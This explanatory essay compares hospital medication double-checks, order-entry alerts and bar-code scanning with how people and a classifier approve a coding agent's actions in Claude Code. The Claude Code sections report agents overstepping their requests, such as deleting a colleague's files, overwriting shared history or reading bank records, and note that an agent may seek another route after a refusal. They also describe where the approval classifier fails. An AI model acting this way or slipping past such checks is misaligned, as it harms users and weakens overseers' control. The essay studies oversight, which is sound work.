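### When the second person really does check separately

Westbrook's team has since run a trial in which paired nurses had to check independently of each other. In 41 two-hour simulations with planted drug errors, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked both alone and in pairs. Nurses working alone found 66.3% of the errors, and pairs found 77.7%.

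So independent checks can help, but by less than the multiplication in the first section predicts. If two nurses each caught 66.3% of errors and failed independently, 0.337 × 0.337, or 11%, of errors would get past both, and the pair would catch 89%. The real pairs achieved about half of that improvement over a single nurse.

One reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when other people share the task. Westbrook writes that a nurse was 10% less likely to detect the planted errors as the first checker in a pair than when working alone. Pairs as a whole still caught more of the errors than nurses working alone.

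The effect of double-checking also depended on experience. Among nurses with at least five years' experience, detection rose from 63.2% alone to 82.5% with an independent double-check. Among newer nurses, the change from 73.0% to 67.0% was not significant. Pairs needed about five more minutes for each set of drugs, and most of the nurses said they could not check this way on a busy ward. The simulation was also an easier test than real work, because it had 640 chances to spot an error in 1,160 doses, whereas a nurse on a real ward may check for weeks without seeing a dangerous error.

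Studies outside hospitals have found similar results. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains, and those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the monitoring of an automated system found 25% fewer of its failures than people who worked alone, and even their combined result was no better than one person's. When they expected feedback on their own performance, they worked as hard as people working alone, and the team did better than one person. Hospitals that keep double-checks might therefore benefit from recording each nurse's findings separately instead of collecting two signatures on one answer.

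### Which checks are worth keeping

Westbrook wants hospitals to end mandatory double-checking and let nurses decide when they need a second opinion. She points to an American children's intensive-care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, the researchers found no increase in reported errors, deaths or length of stay. This is only partly reassuring, because voluntary reports miss most drug injuries and a few extra errors would be hard to see in a unit's death rate.

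The case for keeping some checks rests on the drugs where one mistake can kill. Even a check that catches a small share of errors may be worth six minutes if the drug is a strong intravenous opioid. Koyama and colleagues note that the studies in their review could hardly have detected this benefit, because catastrophic errors are so rare. Zhao and colleagues report that two-person checks of infusion pump settings at an American children's hospital rose from none to 90% of cases, and that staff caught and corrected four programming errors before the drugs reached the patients.

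Massenzi, Parladori and colleagues (2026), in *Medical error in neonatal units*, found that Italian units which double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs were far more likely to report five or more errors a year than units which double-checked everything (odds ratio 6.00). The selective units were probably better at noticing and reporting their errors. Of the 34 selective units, 24 reported that many errors, compared with nine of the 24 units that did no double-checks. If selective checking were the cause, it would have to be worse than not checking. Units with electronic reporting systems also reported more errors.

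A British project, NIHR SafetyNet's *Single and Safe Intervention for MEDication administration (SaSI-MEDs)* (2025), aims to find out whether hospitals can drop unnecessary double-checks and save money without increasing harm.

ISMP takes a position between Westbrook's and the blanket rule. It advises hospitals to start from the specific error they hope to catch, rather than require double-checks for every high-risk drug or every child. Its example is chemotherapy, where the dose depends on the patient's body surface area. A hospital may find that the prescriber, the computer, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists have all calculated or confirmed that area, but nobody has checked that the drug is due on that day of the treatment cycle. Having another nurse repeat the calculation would add little. ISMP would use the independent check to confirm the treatment day, preferably in the pharmacy,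 before the drug reaches the ward.

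## Computer checks at the order and at the bedside

A computer can compare a drug with an order thousands of times a day without the fatigue or trust in a colleague's word that can weaken a human check. Hospitals use computer checks at both ends of the medication chain. Computerized order entry checks a prescription as the doctor writes it, and bar-code scanning checks the drug and the patient's identity just before the nurse gives the dose. In the best-known trials, each cut dangerous errors by about half, but they catch different errors and staff can bypass both.

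### Checking the order as the doctor writes it

With order entry, a doctor types the prescription into an on-screen form. *Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) with Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSSs)* (Kaushal and Bates, 2001) describes two kinds of protection. The form accepts only complete orders in a standard format, so nobody can leave out the route or write an illegible dose. Most systems add decision-support software, which suggests usual doses and may compare the order with the patient's allergies, laboratory results and other drugs. It can also prompt the doctor for a related order, such as glucose tests for a patient starting insulin.

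The form prevents some errors outright. The software detects others at the cheapest possible moment, when correcting a mistake means retyping a number.

Brigham and Women's Hospital, one of the two hospitals in the 1993 Harvard study, built its own system. It checked doses against a permitted range, displayed relevant laboratory results during ordering and looked for allergies and interactions, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention* (2011). Bates, Leape, Cullen and colleagues (1998), in *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention*, counted serious errors that nobody caught before they reached the patient, on the same six units before and after the system arrived:

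| Uncaught serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured the patient | 4.69 | 3.88 | −17% |
| Could have injured the patient but did not | 5.99 | 0.98 | −84% |
| All | 10.7 | 4.86 | −55% |

About six-sevenths of the 55% fall was in errors that had done no damage. The 17% fall in injuries could easily be due to chance (P = 0.37). The errors that injure people may depend more on judgement, which a form cannot check, or there may have been too few injuries to show a larger benefit.

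Errors also fell at every stage of the chain, which is odd for a check on orders. Legible, complete orders may well have helped pharmacists and nurses avoid their own mistakes. But something else in the hospital could have improved over the same time, and a before-and-after comparison can't distinguish these explanations.

The hospital's second trial followed three medical units for seven to ten weeks in each of four years, once before order entry and three times after it, with more elaborate software each time. By the last period, errors other than missed doses had fallen by 81% and uncaught serious errors by 86%. *Providers benchmark to reduce medication errors* (1999), a trade newsletter's report, gives the same figures. The 86% is based on few cases. Uncaught serious errors fell from thirteen in the first period, of which five injured patients and eight could have, to two in the last,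 both of which injured patients.

The computer appears to have been good at stopping frequency and allergy errors. In the detailed counts, wrong frequencies fell from 43 to 4, and orders for a drug to which the patient had a documented allergy fell from ten to none. The software checked a single allergy record every time, which worked better than having several people copy from one handwritten note.

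But the software also caused errors. A badly designed screen for ordering potassium chloride led to 77 wrong doses in the first period with order entry and 101 in the second. Staff seem to have caught nearly all of them, because the number of dangerous errors they intercepted rose from 27 to 82 and then 106, while the number they missed kept falling. The hospital then redesigned the screen and the potassium errors disappeared. If the pharmacists and nurses had stopped checking orders because the computer already did, the wrong doses could have injured many people.

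Both trials tested software that the Brigham had written for itself and was strongly committed to making work. *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates* is a better test of what a hospital can buy, because the study also followed wards that did not get a system. It separates procedural errors, such as incomplete or unclear orders, from clinical errors, such as a wrong drug or dose. On the wards that got the software, serious procedural errors fell from 81 in 1,053 admissions to 3 in 629. Serious clinical errors fell by about 23% per admission, but they also fell by about 21% on the comparison wards, so the software probably made little difference to them.

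### Warnings that doctors dismiss

Decision-support software usually lets doctors override its warnings, and they mostly do. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction warnings. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the warnings on average, and between 55.4% and 95.7% in individual studies. A 2006 review of drug-safety warnings of all kinds had already reported a range of 49% to 96%, as cited in *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* (Riedmann, Jung and colleagues, 2011).

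An override can be the right decision. The doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs together for years, or may already have ordered blood tests to watch for trouble. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another, so no single figure is very useful. The reasons doctors enter don't establish whether an override was appropriate either. A doctor who enters "Will monitor", a common reason, could have a careful plan or could just be choosing the quickest way to close the alert.

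Poor warnings explain much of the dismissal. Pharmaceutical Press, a publisher of drug information, describes a study of an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts over ten months were clinically appropriate. Clinicians overrode more than 90%, and in most cases their response was judged correct. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have been right 93% of the time but would have missed all 28 appropriate ones.

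Riedmann and colleagues use the term alert fatigue for when warnings take up so much time and mental energy that clinicians wrongly dismiss important ones along with the rest. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* says that after enough false alarms, overriding can become a habit that no longer involves a decision. Approval fatigue in people who supervise AI agents is much the same.

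For a check that only warns, the detection rate is the share of errors that trigger a warning multiplied by the share of those warnings that somebody heeds. Suppose the software flags 90 of 100 dangerous orders, and doctors heed one warning in five, whatever it is about. The check then stops 18 of the 100. Doctors presumably heed serious warnings more often than that, but the example shows why more sensitive software may not help. If the software flags 99 of the dangerous orders but also raises twice as many false alarms, and doctors respond by heeding one warning in ten, the check stops only about ten.

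Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis sent its computer's warnings to pharmacists first, with much better results. The computer screened for 130 dangerous drug combinations and gave pharmacists a daily list with clinical details, and the pharmacists then contacted the doctors. *Providers benchmark to reduce medication errors* reports that doctors stopped at least one of the drugs in 92% of patients who were taking cisapride, a stomach drug, with a drug it should not be combined with. Cisapride's interactions were unusually dangerous, so doctors might also have heeded a plain computer warning more often than usual. Still, the pharmacists had already removed the irrelevant cases, and a phone call from a colleague is harder to dismiss than an on-screen warning.

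It is still uncertain whether interaction warnings make patients safer. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan's review assessed clinical outcomes. The review *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* searched for controlled studies from 1990 to the end of 2024 and found only eight.

### Scanning the drug and the wristband

Nurses use bar-code scanning at the bedside, the last step in the chain, where the Boston staff had caught almost no errors. Before giving a drug, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's package. The software checks both against the doctor's order and records the dose in an electronic medication record. If the drug, patient, dose or time doesn't match, the nurse gets a warning before giving the drug.

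Poon, Keohane, Yoon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, tested bar-code scanning at one academic hospital. Research nurses watched staff nurses give 14,041 doses, roughly 6,700 on units without scanning and 7,300 on units with it. According to Wang (2011), in *Use of Bar-Code Technology to Reduce Drug Administration Errors*, the observers stepped in if they saw an error about to happen but still counted it. They then compared their notes with the doctors' orders, and a panel of doctors, nurses and pharmacists confirmed each error and judged how much harm it could have done.

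| | Without scanning | With scanning | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors other than timing, share of doses | 11.5% | 6.8% | 41.4% |
| Potential adverse drug events from these errors, share of doses | 3.1% | 1.6% | 50.8% |
| Transcription errors, share of orders copied | 6.1% | 0% | 100% |

Timing errors, meaning doses at least an hour early or late, fell by 27.3%, but the potential injuries from them did not change significantly.

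The transcription errors disappeared because the new system sent each order directly from the doctor's screen to the nurses' screens. Previously, someone had copied each order onto a paper record for the nurses. Scanning played no part in this improvement. Removing the copying step prevented the errors, and it worked better than any check in the study.

The hospital already had electronic order entry before the study began, but nurses giving medication at the bedside still made an error other than timing in more than one dose in ten.

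### What a before-and-after study can show

In a before-and-after study, researchers count errors, introduce a change, count again and attribute the difference to the change. But anything else that changed in the meantime, such as new staff, different patients or extra training, can also contribute to the difference. In the study of commercial prescribing systems, for example, serious clinical errors fell by about a fifth on wards where nothing had been installed, although that fall could have been due to chance.

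Poon's team made all their observations within nine months, so slow changes had less time to build up. The fall from 11.5% to 6.8% over thousands of doses is too large to be luck. But the hospital introduced the electronic record, the scanners, the training and the on-site support together, so the study can't show how much each contributed. The observers also walked beside the nurses and could see whether they were holding scanners, which might have biased the notes.

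Wang points out that being watched probably changed how the nurses worked. If it made them scan more consistently than usual, the benefit would be smaller on an ordinary day. Even under observation, they gave about 20% of doses on the bar-code units without scanning.

Wang suggests that this skipping may explain why errors did not fall further, but it can explain only part of the remaining errors. If the unscanned fifth of doses kept the old error rate of 11.5%, they would account for 2.3 of the remaining 6.8 percentage points. The other 4.5 points would come from scanned doses, about 5.6% of which would still contain an error.

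The rest of the research is weaker than this study. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Scanning medication administration systems* (2021) concludes that scanning probably reduces administration errors, but notes that much of the evidence comes from before-and-after studies with no comparison group. Most of the hospitals in those studies, like Poon's, were introducing electronic records at the same time as scanning.

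### Which errors each check can see

A check compares two things and can find an error only if they disagree. Order entry compares the order with the patient's record and a set of drug rules. Scanning compares the package and the wristband with the order.

| Error | Order entry | Bar-code scan |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders ten times the usual dose | Yes, if the software has a limit for the drug | No |
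| Doctor orders a drug to which the patient is allergic | Yes, if the allergy is on record | No |
| Doctor enters the order in another patient's record | Only if it conflicts with that record | No |
| Pharmacy sends the wrong drug, correctly labelled | No | Yes |
| Nurse brings the drug meant for the next bed | No | Yes, if she scans the patient's own wristband |
| Nurse gives the whole of a 10 mg syringe when the order is for 4 mg | No | No, if she has already scanned the syringe |
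| Nurse sets the infusion pump too fast | No | No |

Both checks can miss the error in the third row. Kaushal and Bates describe how a doctor can leave the terminal, come back, open the wrong patient's record from a list and enter a sensible order in it. If the dose is normal and the patient has no relevant allergy, the order passes. The bedside scanner then confirms that the drug was ordered for this patient.

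So a good scanner can't make up for a weak check on orders. If 100 wrong orders go in and order entry stops half, the other 50 all pass the scan, because it can't detect a wrong order. In the customer database from the first section, the equivalent would be a program that compares each merge with the approved list of pairs. It would stop the agent from merging a pair that isn't on the list, but it would allow the merge of the father and son because they are on it.

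Bar codes also identify packages, not their contents. The nurse who drew insulin and Lasix into each other's syringes could have scanned both labels without triggering a warning. These checks are better at catching a mismatch that shows on the label than a mistake made after the label goes on.

A wrong reference can be worse than none if people trust it. At the Cleveland Clinic, radiotherapy machines would start only when their settings matched a prescription that staff had typed into the computer for that day. *Providers benchmark to reduce medication errors* reports that Roger Macklis studied 1,925 patients there for a year and attributed 15% of the errors he found to the checking system itself. Most of these were digits swapped when someone typed in the prescription. None did serious harm, but some would probably have been noticed on a handwritten form. Staff trusted the wrong numbers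 because they were in the computer, and the machine required every treatment to match them.

### How nurses get around the scanner

A scan is useful at the bedside because it ties a particular drug to a particular person. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, found that nurses often broke that tie. The researchers watched nurses at two American hospitals, interviewed staff at five, sat in on meetings about the systems and studied the computer logs. They identified 15 kinds of workaround, including these:

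- Nurses made copies of patients' wristbands and kept them on doorjambs, carts, clipboards or belt rings. One form of this was a set of wristbands worn like bangles on the nurse's sleeve. The computer recorded a correct patient, who might be several rooms away.
- They scanned drugs for several patients in advance and carried them around together on a cart.
- They scanned one packet four times when the dose needed four packets, so the scanner never saw the other three.
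- They left the computer cart in the corridor because it didn't fit into the room, then scanned the patient inside, where they could not see a wrong-patient warning on its screen.

Some nurses also stopped reading the label because they relied on the scanner to catch errors, so the scanner replaced a human check instead of adding to it.

Koppel and colleagues found 31 causes of this behavior, which laziness does little to explain. The causes included torn or smudged bar codes, wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, flat batteries, patchy wireless signals and emergencies. Sometimes the software rejected the right dose because the pharmacy had sent two 20 mg tablets and the software would accept only one 40 mg tablet.

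In one month of logs from four of the hospitals, nurses charted 307,698 doses. They overrode the drug scan for 10.3% of those doses and gave a reason. They overrode the wristband scan on 4.2% of the occasions when they gave a patient one or more drugs. These figures leave out scans of copied wristbands, which look like ordinary scans in a log, so someone has to watch the nurse to find them.

Dutch researchers observed nurses giving barcode-scanned medication in four general hospitals between 2014 and 2016, without telling them what they were looking for. The study covered 5,793 doses, according to *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*. In *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) report that nurses used workarounds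 for 66% of the doses, and that errors were more common in those doses. The workarounds may not have caused all the extra errors, because a missing label or a hectic shift makes a nurse more likely both to skip a scan and to make a mistake.

The Patient Safety Solutions newsletter *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes the first nurse its author watched using a new scanning system. The label on the drug was smudged, so she copied the label from the order-entry system and pasted it in. This was a primed check with a computer in place of the second nurse, because the computer compared the order with a copy of the order and found a match.

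### A warning to dismiss or a step that stops

An order-entry warning is easier to get past without thinking than a failed bedside scan. A doctor can dismiss a drug-interaction warning with one click, and the order goes ahead. A nurse whose scan doesn't match has to find another bar code, type a reason or give up on the dose.

The override rates for interaction warnings (80%) and drug scans (about 10%) aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of warnings and the second is a share of all doses, most of which never triggered a warning. Neither study tested the same check as both a warning and a stop, so the rates don't show that stops work eight times better. Scanning systems with an override button are also only partial stops, and the workarounds show how determined busy people can be to get past them.

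A check that nobody can override stops a flagged order from going any further by that route. Riedmann and colleagues propose reserving such checks for life-threatening alerts and showing minor ones without interrupting the doctor. They also suggest showing all alerts when the doctor prescribes, but only the most severe when the nurse gives the drug. A false alarm delays treatment at the bedside but wastes only a few seconds during ordering.

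Choosing which alerts clinicians should not be able to override is the hard part. When Riedmann's team asked five experts what should decide an alert's priority, four named the patient's clinical condition and three named the severity of the possible effect. An unusual dose may be an error for one patient and the correct treatment for the next, and software that blocks it for both will wrongly block the second patient's treatment, with no way for anyone to override it.

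Infusion pumps already use both kinds of check, through a built-in library of drugs and safe rates. Nurses can override a soft limit but must change a setting that breaks a hard limit. They can avoid both by programming the pump without the library. In *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, hospitals whose pumps gave more alerts tended to use the library less. The correlation was weak (−0.24), and the causation could run in either direction. Attempts to exceed hard limits were not correlated with library use. If frequent alerts do drive nurses away from the library, too many soft limits could lead them to bypass the hard limits as well.

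## Approving each action in a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's own computer. Until August 2026, it needed the user's approval by default before running most commands, so users had to notice the rare dangerous command among many harmless ones. In an experiment that Anthropic published that month, people approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, while an automated classifier let through 11%. Anthropic has since made the classifier the default reviewer, and a person now decides only in a few situations.

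### What the user sees and decides

In the older arrangement, which Anthropic calls Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to the product's documentation, *Permission modes*. A shell command is a line of text that the operating system carries out, and a short one can install a program or delete a folder. The user reads the command in a prompt and can approve it, reject it, or approve it and tell Claude Code not to ask again about similar ones.

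The user has to judge what a proposed command will do and whether the task calls for it, and the text of the command may not be enough to tell either. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which follows instructions stored in one of the project's files. The same command could delete only the build files in one project, but the source code and its saved history in another.

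*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. Approval prompts that showed a command but not its effects contributed to 31 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, usually to avoid answering hundreds of prompts.

A user who doubts a command can check the project file, but that takes time, and many users don't even read the whole prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission prompts. It found that 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. About three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A user who skims a command and finds it plausible is doing little more than a second nurse who double-checks after being told the first nurse's answer.

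Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code later can't make up for a careless approval, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

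Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This may be because heavy users hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but the gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents.

People who supervise agents develop approval fatigue, much as doctors develop alert fatigue. A third of the practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful, and one interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Fatigue also leads people to remove the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Nearly all of those rules were broad enough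 to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

To measure how well people review prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one routine prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands.

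| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

(Anthropic gives the totals for each reviewer and the two cells where they disagreed. The other numbers follow by subtraction.)

The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check behind the classifier. They rejected only six of the 116 commands it allowed, or 5%. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have rejected about 16. Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. People reviewing fewer prompts might do better, but the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

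The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the natural explanation. Some of the fall could also reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since those who approve everything unread get through prompts faster than those who stop to think.

Early in the session, when the testers had seen few prompts, they approved about five in six of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can't explain that initial rate. Even if a shorter queue of prompts kept people as alert as they were at the start, they would still miss most of the dangerous commands planted in the experiment.

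### What the test environment leaves out

The testers were hired to work in a folder made for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose and less reason to read a deletion command than a developer with unfinished work in the folder. A developer also knows the project and may recognise the name of a database that customers depend on. Both differences suggest that 13.6% is too low for people working on their own systems. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, though they may have directed that care at the coding.

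Planting a single command in each session kept dangerous commands rare, as they presumably are in ordinary work, and prevented testers from learning from the first one to look for a second. But it yields only one decision per person. The result would be the same if one tester in seven read every prompt or if every tester had a one-in-seven chance of noticing. A company could look for good reviewers in the first case, but would have to change the prompt in the second. The fall during long sessions suggests that attention varies within a person as well as between people, unless the fall is entirely due to differences between the testers who got that far and those who didn't.

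The experiment's results also don't include the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless commands that the reviewer stops. A detection rate means little without it, because a reviewer who rejected every prompt would catch all 1,053 dangerous commands but make the agent useless. Anthropic measured the classifier's false alarm rate in a different test with different actions.

The choice of commands may also have favoured the classifier, which compares each action with what the user has asked for. A dangerous command inserted into an unrelated coding task is likely to fail that comparison, whereas an agent's real mistakes tend to look like part of the task.

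People did much better in another experiment. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 participants who approved or denied every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaches.

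The participants' task was easier because the prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Participants also disagreed about what counted as too much help. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport unasked, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. The rate therefore measures how often people objected to different kinds of overreach, and can't be compared directly with how often testers noticed a dangerous command.

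Yan's experiment also tested, on a small scale, whether removing harmless prompts helps. For another 44 participants, an automated reviewer approved eight harmless actions, leaving ten prompts instead of 18, including all seven overreaching ones. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than those who saw all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so this result doesn't contradict the decline after 50. But it is another reason to doubt that reducing the number of prompts is enough by itself.

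### Rejecting a plan is not catching an error

Anthropic reports that, in real use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts and 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That is probably true, but the figures can't show that people catch more errors in plans.

In plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a proposal before it edits any source files. The user can then approve the plan and let the agent run in auto mode, approve it and review each edit, or choose "No, keep planning" and tell Claude what to change. People may choose the last option because they found a mistake, thought of another requirement, prefer a different approach or want a shorter plan. All of these look like rejections, but most are ordinary parts of working out what to build.

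The 3% is just as hard to interpret. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects those ten and approves 99% of prompts, while a reviewer who rejects 30 harmless prompts approves 97% and misses all ten dangerous ones. Calculating a detection rate requires knowing which requests should have been rejected. This was known in the August experiment because the bad requests were planted, but nothing comparable exists for the plans.

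People may also reject plans more often because they have more opinions about them. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 54% when it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers can spot a misunderstanding of the task in a plan and correct it with one message, but the plan may not yet include a destructive command, such as the mistaken merge in the customer database.

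Rejecting a command also settles less than rejecting a plan. A user who refuses one deletion may object to deleting that file, to deleting it at that moment, or to deleting anything at all. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users specify which, because an agent that interprets the refusal narrowly may look for another way to do the same thing.

### Auto mode moves the person

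Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, gives most approval decisions to a second AI model, the classifier. It sorts actions roughly as follows:

| What happens | Actions |
|---|---|
| The action runs without review | Reading and searching files, and most edits to files inside the project folder |
| The classifier decides | Most shell commands, web requests, use of outside services, and file changes outside the project folder |
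| A person decides | Actions the user has marked "ask", deletion of critical folders, and blocked work after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session |

Edits inside the project can run without approval because people can review them afterwards in version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files. Whether an action needs approval therefore depends on how hard it is to reverse, but only roughly, since many shell commands that need approval are also harmless.

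Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, describes the classifier's two stages. The first is fast, gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. Anything it flags goes to the second, which reasons before deciding. Both receive mainly the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier towards approval, and removes the results of tool calls mainly because they may contain hostile instructions. When engineers put both back, the classifier did worse on a test set of overreaching actions. Its review is therefore closer to an independent check than to one primed by the agent.

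If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue. A mistaken block usually leads to one retry, and the user doesn't have to intervene. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three consecutive blocks or 20 in total. Once the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

This rule brings in a person when the classifier has repeatedly refused actions. The person can then approve legitimate work that the classifier wrongly blocked, or stop an agent that keeps trying something harmful. But when the classifier approves an overreaching action, the action runs at once, and a person no longer checks it first.

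Users can restore some of that judgement by setting limits in advance. If they tell Claude "don't push" or ask it to wait for their review before deploying, the classifier treats the instruction as a reason to block matching actions. The limit can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space, because the classifier rereads the instruction from the conversation each time. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

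### How often the classifier is wrong

For its March article, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached. The two-stage system blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed nine of the overreaching ones (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

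The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, which would interrupt the agent often, but it missed only 6.6% of the overreaching ones. The second stage clears most of the false alarms, but it also clears some actions that the first stage was right to flag.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent tried to overwrite the shared history. The request was related to that action but didn't authorise it. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

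Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) independently tested the same weakness in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave coding agents maintenance tasks with deliberately vague requests. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent should delete only the user's own files, but it also proposes deleting a colleague's, and the permission checker approves. Claude Code's classifier let through 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope and blocked 19 of 52 that were within it.

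| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Harmful or unauthorised actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, clearly dangerous commands (August 2026) | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Real overreaching actions (March 2026) | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions |
| Vague maintenance requests (Yang and colleagues) | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |

The table shows how much a detection rate depends on the kind of error, as it did in hospitals. It doesn't show a trend, because the tests used different versions of the classifier. The classifier also gave inconsistent answers to the vague cases. When Yang and colleagues had it judge the original requests again, it missed 10 of the 24 actions one time and 16 another.

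Across the three products in the study, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so a reviewer with only that information could not apply them. When the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope, Claude Code's classifier missed two of the 24 actions instead of 16, and it also blocked far fewer permitted ones. A stronger model from the same company brought no such improvement. It missed fewer actions only because it often refused to give a verdict, which Claude Code treats as a block.

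The added sentence helped the agents even more than the checkers. In 384 reruns with the scope stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action, so the checkers had nothing to catch. Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the benchmark's answer key, and real users will state their limits less completely. Still, the person making the request usually knows whose files they mean. Asking them at the start may prevent more errors than asking them to approve each deletion, especially if the prompt doesn't show who owns the files.

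### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's best evidence on actual harm comes from real sessions in May and June 2026. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the 0–10 severity scale, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

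These sessions come from real work with real stakes, so they avoid the main weakness of the experiment. But Anthropic took them only from sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data, so they are not a sample of all sessions.

That selection could create a gap by itself. For example, there might be 100,000 sessions in each mode, with serious harm in 63 of each. If the pipeline flags 1,000 of the manual sessions, including all 63, the rate among flagged sessions is 6.3%. If it flags 2,625 of the auto mode sessions, including all 63, perhaps because it flags unattended agents more readily, the rate is 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally harmful per session. The pipeline might equally make manual approval look better than it is, in which case the true gap would be larger than the reported one. Readers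 can't tell from the published percentages which is true.

Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Some may have kept approving by hand because they were working on live systems, where a mistake is more likely to reach severity 7. The "manual approval" group also includes many users with broad rules that let commands run without the user seeing them. The comparison may fairly reflect how people used the two modes, but it doesn't show how well a careful reviewer would do.

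### Where a person still approves

Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In its March article, Anthropic had already warned that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of such changes, and said that switching to it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually checked every action.

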